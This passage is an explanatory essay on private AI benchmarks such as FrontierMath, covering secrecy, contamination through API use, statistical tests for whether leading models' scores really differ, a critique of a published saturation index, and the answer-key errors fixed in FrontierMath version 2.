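# Private AI benchmarks: judging when they are saturated and verifying their scores

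## What a private benchmark keeps secret, and who holds it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to different AI models to compare them. Many classic benchmarks are public, and anyone can download the questions and answers. A private benchmark is one whose problems, answers or grading are not public. Its holder, the organisation that keeps it, decides who may see it or be tested on it. Holders usually keep benchmarks private because language models learn from much of the text on the internet, and may have already learned from a test posted there.

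Some prominent claims about AI now rest on tests of this kind. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the 2026 announcement of the model of that name, the company gives Astra a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Apart from two published samples, the public cannot read those problems. Someone deciding whether to believe the figure, and how much to make of it, would want to know several things:

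- How many problems there are. Tier 4 has 41 private ones, so the 97.6% in OpenAI's table of results corresponds to 40 right answers.
- Whether the stored answers are themselves correct.
- Whether the model, or the company that trained it, had met the problems before.
- Who ran the test, with what software and budget, and how often the model could try. OpenAI reports the best score at any effort setting, and ran its own models in its research environment or through its programming interface.
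- Whether anyone else could run the test again and get the same result.
- Whether success on such problems means that a model is good at research mathematics, or at something narrower.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark has six parts, and its holder can hide some and publish the rest. The first two are the problems and the answer key, which is the stored set of correct answers. The third is the grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, and decides whether an answer counts as correct. The fourth is the harness, the software that gives the model the problems and sets the prompt, the tools, the budget and the rules on retrying. The fifth is a rule for combining the grader's verdicts into one score, often the share of problems solved. The last is the holder's statement of what the test is meant to measure, ideally with evidence that it does.

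FrontierMath, for example, is held by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. It has had 338 problems since 12 June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Tiers 1 to 3 contain 295 of them, ranging from undergraduate problems to ones fit for an advanced graduate student, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Tier 4 contains the other 43. Ten problems from the lower tiers and two from Tier 4 are public, and scores normally refer to the remaining 285 and 41. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours. The model may reason at length and run Python code, up to a limit of a million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), but it has to submit an answer at 660,000. The answer is a short Python function that returns a number or some other mathematical object, and an automatic check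 awards it one point or none. The prompt also asks for an explanation, which earns no points. Epoch AI publishes the prompt and the harness code, so only the remaining problems and their answer key are secret. OpenAI, the benchmark's funder, can also see part of this material.

The harness is easy to overlook, but it can change a score a lot. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for one model on the same test, which requires working out how unfamiliar environments behave. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and condenses long conversations, and that run cost less ($19,000 against $26,000). OpenAI's announcement leads with the 99.9% and mentions the harness only in a footnote.

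### Contamination, and exposure through use

Contamination is the presence of test problems or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can score well from memory. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) trained very small language models directly on the questions of HELM-lite, a public suite of ten tests from Stanford. One model, trained on the test questions of MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, scored 89.7% on MMLU, compared with 80.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best genuine entry on the leaderboard. The small model scored below 3% on each of the other nine tests. Hasan and colleagues concede that normal practice is unlikely to look like this deliberate cheating, but the MMLU score alone would not have revealed it.

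Accidental contamination is harder to establish. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites an early observation that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. The sample is small, though the difference is large. The line between memory and skill is also not always clear, especially in mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) points out that a model may copy a solution from the literature or recombine known techniques in a way that amounts to legitimate research, and that it can be hard to judge where a given solution falls between the two.

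Keeping a test off the internet closes the most obvious route into the training data, but the problems can still get there when someone uses the test. Companies run their leading commercial models on servers they control, so a tester has to send every problem in full through the company's programming interface (its API) or its website. The company may log the problems, and a logged problem can end up in the training data of a later model. Contamination therefore becomes possible once somebody uses a private benchmark on a commercial model, although a discussion session at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, was announced with the promise that with benchmarks no model has ever seen, "contamination becomes impossible by design".

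Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that Epoch's usual software kept timing out with GPT-5.2 Pro, so Epoch ran the model by hand on the ChatGPT website, on all 48 private problems then in Tier 4. Twenty of them were a holdout set, which Epoch had kept even from OpenAI but now had to enter into OpenAI's own website. OpenAI's servers received the questions and the model's attempts, but not the answer key or any indication of which attempts were right. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes another manual round, in which the models also had web search. Epoch reasoned that the problems were not online and that looking up papers was fair. That seems right, but a search query can carry part of a problem to another company. Neither episode is evidence that anyone trained on the questions.

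Benchmark holders have partial defences. OpenAI offers eligible API customers "Zero Data Retention", but an outside reader has to trust that it covered the run in question. Scale AI, which sells training data and also runs private tests, blocks models that may have seen its prompts through an API. Truong and colleagues think that hiding a set of problems once is not enough, and that the holder has to keep rotating the hidden set, write new items or limit how often models are given the old ones.

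### What to hide and what to publish

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. Content covers the problems, the answer key, the rule for matching an answer to the key and the rule for combining results into a score. Design covers the ability the test is supposed to measure (the "construct" in psychological testing) and the evidence that scores reflect it.

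Truong and colleagues base part of their case for secrecy on economic theory. In a model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, an employer hides how much each measure of performance counts towards the reward, and a worker who cannot tell which measure to favour spreads effort across them. Similarly, a developer who cannot see the test has less to gain from tuning a model to particular questions. But Truong and colleagues also report theoretical results in which secrecy backfires. Several developers could pool their scores and infer a good deal about a fixed hidden test, and an evaluator who does not know what the developers believe about the test can end up with a less accurate one.

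The division between content and design is unclear for the scoring rule. Truong and colleagues define the rule as content, which they would hide, but they also list scoring criteria among the things to disclose when they argue for open design. Disclosure seems better, because readers cannot interpret a percentage without knowing how it was calculated, and FrontierMath gives little away by announcing that each right answer earns one point. Truong and colleagues' example in favor of secrecy is Chatbot Arena, where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. They argue that publishing its ranking formula encourages developers to tune for it, and they mention that Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model there and published only the strongest. A secret formula might make tuning harder, but it would not have stopped Meta from picking the best of 27,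 because Meta only needed to see the results.

Their ratings of four existing tests show how differently holders have drawn the line:

| Test | Holder | Secrecy of content | Openness of design | Trust in the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Scale AI | High | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| Chatbot Arena | LMSys | Medium to high | Moderate | Medium to high |
| Face Recognition Vendor Test | NIST, the US standards institute | Medium to high | Moderate | High |
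| HELM | Stanford | Low | High | High |

These are judgements, mostly by people who work at Stanford, where HELM comes from. SEAL is a set of leaderboards for skills such as coding and mathematics, with unpublished questions that experts design and review. Chatbot Arena's secrecy comes from its users, who keep supplying new prompts, so there is no fixed set of questions to memorise, even though LMSys releases the prompts and votes. HELM publishes practically everything, and Hasan and colleagues' cheating models on HELM-lite, a reduced version of HELM, show the risk of doing so.

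### The SAT and the face recognition tests

All of this has precedents outside AI. The College Board, which runs the SAT for American college applicants, keeps its live questions confidential and supervises the exam rooms. It also publishes detailed specifications of what the test covers and studies of how well scores predict college grades, and outside specialists review the test's fairness and consistency. Parents can therefore find out what a score is useful for without seeing that year's questions. Truong and colleagues take this as their model for AI.

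The comparison with the SAT fails once the test is given. A student remembers a few questions at best and is unlikely to spread them widely, so a leak stays small. An AI company receives the exact text of every question on every run and can store it indefinitely. It also runs the model during the test and has an interest in the score. Another difference is that the SAT can be checked against the college grades it is meant to predict, while a test of research mathematics has no equally convenient outside measure.

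NIST's face recognition tests are closer in one respect. Vendors submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them all on the same secret images in a standard environment. It often keeps the images secret after an evaluation ends, but publishes its protocols, error rates and analyses of how errors differ between demographic groups. Developers of commercial language models will not hand their models over, so evaluators normally have to send the test data to the model instead. NIST also has no competing product, which Truong and colleagues consider a large part of its credibility.

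### Other holders, and the price of secrecy

Other tests hide different things for different lengths of time. Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, gives entrants public feedback during development and settles the final ranking on a hidden test set. ARC Prize describes the set behind its ARC-AGI-3 scores as "semi-private". Some developers write and hold their own benchmarks. OpenAI reports results on its "Internal Database Migration Tasks", where its own Astra scored 63.9% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 57.8%. First Proof (2026), a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on unpublished research results, keeps its problems secret only until the test is over. It ran five systems on ten problems in early October 2026, and on 14 October it published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports and the system logs.

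A benchmark can also be public if its problems have no known answers to leak. FrontierMath Erdős, a separate benchmark from Epoch, consists of 68 public problems that were unsolved in August 2026. A public proof-checking program checks whether a model has settled one, so anyone can repeat the test. But the problems are very hard. Of the five systems that Adamczewski and Bloom tried, Astra scored 3% and the others scored zero, so the benchmark currently does little to rank them.

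Keeping a test with known answers secret mostly keeps its problems out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them, and this tradeoff is hard to avoid. Truong and colleagues observe that independent researchers cannot verify SEAL's results, study particular mistakes or confirm that no model had seen the questions. Advocates of full openness would rather accept contamination than secrecy, and would manage it by continually adding new problems. Those at the other extreme would give up reproducibility to keep scores free of contamination. A middle option is to publish the test's design and keep its content private. This still requires a good deal of trust, because a description of what a test measures does not let readers check whether a particular question is ambiguous or its stored answer is wrong. Epoch's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of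 the problems, and readers of the earlier scores could have looked for errors only in a handful of published samples.

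## Testing whether the leading models can still be told apart

Readers cannot inspect a private benchmark's problems, but they can do some arithmetic on its scores. The first thing to work out is whether the benchmark still separates the best models, since a lead of two or three points may be luck.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically alike and score near the ceiling, the highest score a perfect solver could get. If the top models are alike but still well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. Saturation lasts until the holder changes the test, but a technical breakthrough can end stagnation by spreading the models' scores out again. The accompanying slides of the same title (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI,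 a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of a test where this can happen.

Neither definition depends on human performance, since models may all beat the experts and still differ from one another. Saturation can also be good news. If the test fairly measured a skill, the leading models now have that skill.

### The error in a score and in a difference

Suppose a model solves a share p of n problems. The standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the chance variation, is

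SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A model's score depends partly on chance, because the test could have included other problems that suited the model better or worse, and because the model might have done better or worse on another run. Someone who cared only about these exact problems could ignore the first source of chance, but people usually want to use the score to judge how well the model does mathematics beyond the test.

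For two models A and B, the standard error of the gap between their scores is

SE of the gap = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

By convention, a gap between two models' scores counts as statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 times its standard error. Two equally good models would produce a gap that large only about 5% of the time.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* covers 285 private problems, and Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on them, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Suppose two hypothetical models did slightly better, with model A solving 267 problems (93.7%) and model B solving 260 (91.2%). Their standard errors would be 1.4 and 1.7 points, and the 2.5-point gap between them would have a standard error of 2.2 points. The gap would be only 1.1 times its standard error, far short of the 1.96 needed for significance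 at the 5% level. The 95% range for the true gap would run from B being about 2 points better to A being about 7 points better, so these scores wouldn't show which model is stronger.

The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of problems, so separating 93.7% from 91.2% with this test would take nearly 900 problems, about three times as many as Tiers 1 to 3 contain. Even then, the test would detect a true gap of that size only about half the time.

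### Comparing the models problem by problem

The calculation above treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of problems, but both models attempted the same 285. Most of these problems don't help show which model is better, because both models solved them or both failed. The test therefore uses only the problems that exactly one model solved. If A and B were equally good, each of these would be as likely to have been solved by A as by B. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one. This is the exact form of McNemar's test.

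A solved seven more problems than B, but many different splits are consistent with that:

| Solved only by A | Solved only by B | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.065 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.14 |
| 25 | 18 | 0.36 |

All five rows have the same published scores, 93.7% and 91.2%. In the last row, the models have no failures in common. The gap is significant at the usual 5% level only if B solved at most one problem that A missed.

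If, of n problems, A alone solved b and B alone solved c, the standard error of the gap is √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n. This gives 0.9 points for the 7 to 0 split and 1.4 points for the 12 to 5 split. Ignoring the pairing gives 2.2 points. Pairing reduces the error because a hard problem is usually hard for both models, so the effect of chance in which problems were selected partly cancels out.

A 7 to 0 split is probably rare, because even a single model does not solve the same problems every time. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on the 48 private problems then in Tier 4, it solved six each time but eight in total, so each run included two problems that the other had missed. One run was on the ChatGPT website and the other used Epoch's own software, which may explain some of the difference. But if two runs of one model can differ on four problems out of 48, then on a set of 285, two different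 models will almost certainly each solve some problems that the other misses.

Only the benchmark's holder has the problem-by-problem results needed to test whether the leading models differ. It could publish b and c for each pair of leading models without revealing anything about the problems, and readers who see a narrow lead should ask for those two numbers.

Without them, a reader can still rule out some claims. A lead of five problems or fewer can never be significant at the 5% level on a single run of each model, however long the test is, because even a 5 to 0 split has a p-value of 0.063. A 6 to 0 split has a p-value of 0.031. Six problems are 2.1 percentage points on Tiers 1 to 3 and 14.6 on Tier 4.

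### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure saturation across the field. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only ones that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. This gave them 60 benchmarks, including FrontierMath. Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of each, such as its age, its size and who wrote the questions.

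For each benchmark, Akhtar and colleagues took the gap between the best score and the fifth best and divided it by the standard error of that gap. Calling this ratio R, they defined a saturation index:

S = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five models have identical scores, and it falls towards 0 as the scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues label values below 0.01 "very low", then "low" up to 0.3, "moderate" up to 0.7, "high" up to 0.9 and "very high" above that. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were high or very high, including 14 that were very high.

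The figure of 29 includes stagnated benchmarks as well as saturated ones. Akhtar and colleagues had no independent estimate of each test's ceiling, so they used the best observed score instead. This puts the top model at the ceiling by definition, and the index measures only how close the scores are to each other. LiveBench, a test whose questions change regularly, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that this is stagnation.

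A more serious difficulty is that Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of questions, n, instead of n itself. They did this to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, since the benchmarks in their sample range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. This treats a test of 285 problems as if it had 17. If models A and B above are the two ends of the range, the index is 0.93 ("very high") with the study's default and 0.29 ("low") with the true number of problems.

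The same recalculation can be done for five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues describe in detail: LiveBench, Math-500 (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions).

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Index in the study | Index with the true number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
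| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.0001 |

The practical conclusion changes most for LiveCodeBench. The study classifies it as saturated, but the gap between the first and fifth models is 2.9 times the ordinary standard error, which most statisticians would accept as a real difference.

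Using the true number of questions but keeping the study's labels would be a little unfair, because even five equally good models would not have identical scores. If their chance errors were independent, the best would typically beat the worst by about 1.6 standard errors, which gives an index of 0.07, or "low". The labels therefore only make sense with inflated errors. Some inflation is also reasonable, because public leaderboards mix results from different prompts and software, and questions on related topics carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. But using the square root of the number of questions inflates the error by a factor of 2.5 for 41 problems, 4 for 285 and 10 for 10,000, and Akhtar and colleagues provide no measurements showing that noise grows in this way. On any test with more than about 120 questions, their index can be "high" even when an ordinary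 significance test separates the first model from the fifth.

They checked how much their choices matter. In the table below, k is the number of top models they compared, and α is the power they raised n to (0.5 gives the square root, 1 leaves n unchanged, and 0 removes the effect of size).

| Settings compared | Rank correlation | Benchmarks that keep the same label |
|---|---|---|
| k = 3 and k = 5 | 0.92 | 48.3% |
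| α = 0.5 and α = 0 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| α = 0.5 and α = 1 | 0.92 | 18.3% |

Only 11 of the 60 benchmarks keep their label when the formula uses the actual number of questions, so the headline finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on a setting the researchers chose for convenience. Akhtar and colleagues emphasise the high correlations and add that most benchmarks that change label move only to a neighbouring one. That is a fair point about the ranking, and the study is a decent guide to which benchmarks are more crowded at the top than others.

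### Age, size and who wrote the questions

Akhtar and colleagues report that older benchmarks and smaller ones are more often saturated, and that tests written by experts take longer to saturate. The evidence is stronger for some of these findings than for others.

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% are saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The mean index rises from 0.51 to 0.60. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that this trend is not statistically significant. However, age is one of the two most consistent factors in a regression that includes all the recorded properties. That regression accounts for 88% of the variation in the index, but with only 60 benchmarks and at least nine kinds of predictor, some of the fit may be spurious. Age probably has some effect, given how quickly models improve, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's summary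 suggests.

Size is the other consistent factor, but part of this result follows from how the index is calculated. The index uses the standard error, which depends on the number of questions, so if two benchmarks had the same top five scores, the longer one would automatically get a lower index. The practical advice still holds because longer tests do separate models better, although the data were hardly needed to show this.

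Akhtar and colleagues find less saturation among expert-written benchmarks than among crowdsourced ones of similar age. They name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) as expert-written tests that remained unsaturated despite long use. ARC-AGI no longer supports this very well, because five leading models score between 97.5% and 98.5% on its first version in the results OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra. Expert authors may delay saturation, but even that is uncertain, because the age of benchmarks in the sample differs a good deal between the types of author.

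Most of the other properties made no reliable difference. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than those with free-form answers. English-only tests looked more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average. Heavily cited benchmarks looked more saturated until Akhtar and colleagues adjusted for age. The 40 benchmarks with documented flaws, such as wrong answers or contamination, were more saturated than the other 20, but were also about 21 months older.

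### Whether secrecy slows saturation

Akhtar and colleagues also found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, which they say rejects the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster. In their slides, Akhtar and Reuel list the protective effect of private test sets under the heading "Myth Busting".

The comparison covers 4 private benchmarks and 56 public ones, and four is too few for a simple count of saturated benchmarks to show a significant benefit from secrecy. Even if none of the four had been saturated, so that all 29 saturated benchmarks were public, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, would give a p-value of about 0.11. Akhtar and colleagues compared the index values themselves, which is somewhat more sensitive, but both that comparison and their regression still include only four private benchmarks.

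Their conclusion may still be right. Secrecy protects a test against contamination, but a model that really gets better at mathematics will improve as fast on a secret test as on a public one. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025 to 97.6% fourteen months later, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Nobody knows how much sooner models would have reached that score on a public version. Finding out would require giving the same models pairs of similar tests, one public and one private, over several years.

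So a reader should not take secrecy as a sign that a test still has room to distinguish the best models.

### Small tests, and the current scores on Tier 4

These errors matter most on short tests. Claude Fable 5 scores almost the same on both parts of FrontierMath, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. But the standard error is 2 points on the 285 problems of Tiers 1 to 3 and 5 points on the 41 private problems of Tier 4.

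The Decoder's headline puts Fable 5 ahead of GPT-5.5 by 13 points on Tier 4, with GPT-5.5 at about 75%. That corresponds to 36 problems solved by Fable 5 and roughly 31 by GPT-5.5. The gap is 1.4 times its standard error, and a five-problem lead cannot be statistically significant even if Fable 5 solved every problem that GPT-5.5 did. Fable 5 may well be better at mathematics, but the Tier 4 scores alone do not establish that.

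The simple formula also becomes unreliable on small sets. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro, run on the older version of Tier 4, solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI had access to and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back. This 30-point gap is 2.2 times its standard error by the simple formula, which would make it significant. But Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07, consistent with Epoch's statement that the difference was not significant. The formula also fails near 100%, because it gives a perfect score a standard error of zero. For GPT-6 Astra's 40 out of 41, a better method (Wilson's interval) gives a 95% range from about 87% to just under 100%.

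OpenAI's September table is the fullest set of Tier 4 results for the current version of the problems. The last column below gives the p-value for Astra's lead over each of the other models. Astra missed only one problem, which each rival either missed too or solved, so an outsider can work out the p-value for both cases without seeing problem-by-problem results.

| Model | Problems solved, of 41 | Score | Standard error | p-value for Astra's lead |
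|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 97.6% | 2.4 points | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 87.8% | 5.1 points | 0.13 or 0.22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36 | 87.8% | 5.1 points | 0.13 or 0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 83.0% | 5.9 points | 0.03 or 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 73.2% | 6.9 points | 0.002 or 0.006 |

Astra is clearly better than Opus 5 on these problems. Its lead of almost ten points over each of the two Fable models is not significant, and whether its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is significant depends on a single problem. Sol's score of 83.0% may be an average over several runs, because 34 out of 41 is 82.9%. OpenAI reports each model's score at its best effort setting, which tends to raise scores, and these p-values don't account for that. henry gives Fable 5 a score of 90.2%, which is one problem more than in OpenAI's table, but a one-problem difference is not meaningful on a test this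 short.

Tier 4 is not saturated according to Akhtar and colleagues' index, although OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" it and henry reports that Epoch AI has also declared it saturated. The index for the five models in the table is 0.18 with the study's default and practically zero with the true number of problems, because Opus 5 is so far behind Astra.

The disagreement is about what the word means. According to henry, Epoch made its announcement after Astra solved the last unsolved problem, which meant that every problem in the tier had been solved at least once by some model. That is much easier to achieve than a high score. A model that solved each problem only half the time would very probably solve all 41 at least once if given ten attempts at each. The result shows that none of the 41 problems is beyond current models, but not whether the best models are equally good.

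Tier 4 can still show that a model is weaker than Astra, as it does for Opus 5, but it cannot show that a model is stronger. A model could beat Astra by at most one problem, and a significant lead takes at least six. Models stronger than Astra may already exist. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 had tied with Astra at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

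## Finding the real ceiling: errors in problems, answers and graders

A model that scores 94% may have solved some of the other 6% of the problems and lost the points because of mistakes in the test. Each problem on which the grader rejects the right answer lowers the highest score a model can reach, so a reader needs some idea of how many there are.

One cause is a wrong or incomplete answer key. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Omni-MATH, a public set of 4,428 olympiad-style problems. The problem concerns the pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works, because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17, which divides 9² + 2² = 85. GPT-5 gave a general condition that covers all the solutions, and a grader instructed to trust the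 key marked it wrong.

The error can be in the problem statement instead. If the author leaves out an assumption, several answers may be defensible, but the answer key contains only the one the author had in mind. The grader can also fail, for example by rejecting a right answer written in an unfamiliar form.

Network failures can lower a model's score. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Grok 4 ran into network errors or timeouts on 8 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in July 2025. Epoch scored those problems anyway, which usually meant a mark of zero, so Grok 4 could hardly have scored above 83% on that run, however good it was. It scored 2%, so the errors made little difference, but they would have greatly lowered the score of a model near the top.

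Errors can also raise a score. A model that makes the same mistake as the problem's author gets a point for a wrong answer, and so does a model that has memorised a wrong key. If the grader rejects right answers on a share e of the problems, and a model solves a share a of the rest, then

score = a(1 − e) + w

where w is the share of all problems on which the model gets credit it does not deserve. A perfect solver has a = 1 and w = 0, so the ceiling is 1 − e. A model that has seen the answers can score above it.

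### The first reviews of FrontierMath

Mathematicians submitted each FrontierMath problem with a full solution, and another mathematician reviewed it. Epoch AI then gave a random subsample a second review and found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. It compared this to the error rate of ImageNet, a well-known set of labelled images.

That estimate came from a small sample. The second review covered 35 problems, of which two had wrong answers, six had missing assumptions and two were too easy to guess. These figures come from the 2024 paper by Elliot Glazer and colleagues that introduced the benchmark, as summarised in *FrontierMath*, an encyclopedia-style article on systems-analysis.ru.

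Two out of 35 is 5.7%, which fits the "1 in 20". But with so few problems, the 95% range for the true rate runs from about 2% to 19%. The count also leaves out the six problems with missing assumptions, some of which could have made a model's right answer look wrong. If the three groups did not overlap, 10 of the 35 problems had some defect, which is 29%, with a range from 16% to 45%. So the first sample already contained signs of a much larger problem, and the "1 in 20" figure was low because it counted only the most obvious kind of error.

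Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) used 10% as a conservative figure for the benchmark's error rate. The original estimate was 7%, and 2% of problems had known, uncorrected errors.

On 23 January 2026, Epoch AI corrected two problems in Tier 4. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch regraded the saved answers and found that GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 had solved it. The other had a faulty statement, so the old answers were unusable. Epoch fixed the statement and reran the problem on every model that had scored over 10% on the tier. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at its "high" effort setting solved the corrected version. Each problem was worth 2.1 points on the 48-problem test, so the two together could move a score by 4.2 points. The best score on Tier 4 at about that time was 31%.

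Epoch also found a mistake in the statement of one of the public sample problems. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, giving 281718171540, but the author had meant to ask a question with a different answer. Answers to FrontierMath problems are usually large numbers or complicated expressions, so two models are unlikely to arrive at the same one by chance. If several models agree with each other but not with the key, the holder should suspect an error in the problem.

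### The 2026 review and version 2

In spring 2026, Epoch AI used AI to review the whole benchmark. On 11 May, Epoch announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and said it believed most of the flags were valid. It promised corrected scores after a thorough human review.

The final count was higher. On 12 June, Epoch AI released version 2:

| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Share affected | Problems in version 2 |
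|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

Epoch repaired nearly all the faulty problems in the lower tiers but gave up on more than a third of those in Tier 4, perhaps because these research-level problems were harder to repair.

Mantell and Stewart describe the errors as "small but critical". Epoch's changelog does not divide them into wrong answers, faulty statements and faulty graders, which affect the ceiling differently. No model can honestly get credit for a problem whose answer key is wrong, but a model can sometimes guess what an imprecise question was meant to ask. So the ceiling of version 1 was probably somewhat above 58%, the share of problems without a known fault.

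The 42% is also more than eight times the first estimate of 1 in 20. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consultancy, says Epoch considers the 42% comparable to error rates in other major benchmarks such as ImageNet, but Epoch made that comparison about the 1 in 20 estimate.

### How far scores and rankings moved

Mantell and Stewart report that all scores were higher on version 2 and that the models' rankings were similar. Digital Applied collected Tier 4 scores from news reports and a secondary leaderboard, and two systems have scores for both versions. The problem counts in the table are calculated from the percentages.

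| System | Version 1 | Problems solved, of 48 | Version 2 | Problems solved, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 23 | 75.6% | 31 |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 35.4% | 17 | 72.5% | 29 or 30 |

Digital Applied attributes the near-doubling of GPT-5.5's score mostly to the corrections. That explanation is barely possible. Version 2 has seven fewer private problems in Tier 4. If GPT-5.5 had failed all seven, removing them would raise its score from 17 out of 48 to 17 out of 41, or 41.5%. Epoch corrected only 12 problems in the tier, so to get from 17 to 29 through corrections alone, GPT-5.5 would also need to have failed all 12 before and solved all 12 afterwards. Corrections alone could not have raised the total to 30. A model that still fails about a quarter of the tier would be unlikely to solve every corrected problem, so some of the increase probably came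 from luck or from differences between the two runs. The co-mathematician gained only eight problems, which the corrections could easily explain, although its first run had no limit on computing power while other models' runs did.

These two systems stayed in the same order, but the gap between them shrank from six problems to one or two. A faulty test can therefore rank models correctly but exaggerate or hide the differences between them. It also cannot support claims about absolute ability. Anyone who took GPT-5.5's first score to mean it could solve about a third of such problems was badly misled.

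Graphs that join scores from the two versions can also mislead. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% on Tier 4 of version 1. Claude Fable 5 later scored 87% and 88% on version 2. Fable 5 is presumably a much better model, but part of the difference comes from repairing the test.

### Why leftover errors matter most near the top

Even a careful review misses some errors. If Epoch's review caught 93% of the faulty problems, about 3% of version 2 would still be faulty. That would be eight or nine of the 285 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and the ceiling would be about 97%.

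Faulty problems hardly matter for a weak model. A model that fails half the problems has about 142 misses, and only eight or nine of those would come from faulty problems. But model A from the earlier example, which solved 267 problems, has only 18 misses, and faulty problems would account for nearly half of them. The table gives the share of a model's misses that faulty problems would cause, assuming that no model gets credit on a faulty problem.

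| Leftover error rate | Model scoring 50% | Model scoring 87% | Model scoring 93.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 8% | 16% |
| 3% | 6% | 23% | 48% |
| 5% | 10% | 39% | 79% |

With an error rate of 3%, model A would have solved 96.6% of the sound problems and missed about nine. With an error rate of 6.3%, it would have solved all of them. Without an estimate of the leftover error rate, outsiders cannot tell whether a model that scores 93.7% still has weaknesses the test can detect.

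The effect on comparisons between models is milder. If every model fails the faulty problems, all scores drop equally and the gaps between them don't change. But near the ceiling, models differ by only a few problems, so a few wrong answer keys that happen to match one model's mistakes could reverse the order.

### Errors in tests that outsiders can read

Public tests also contain many errors, even after expert review, so secrecy may not be the reason for FrontierMath's error rate.

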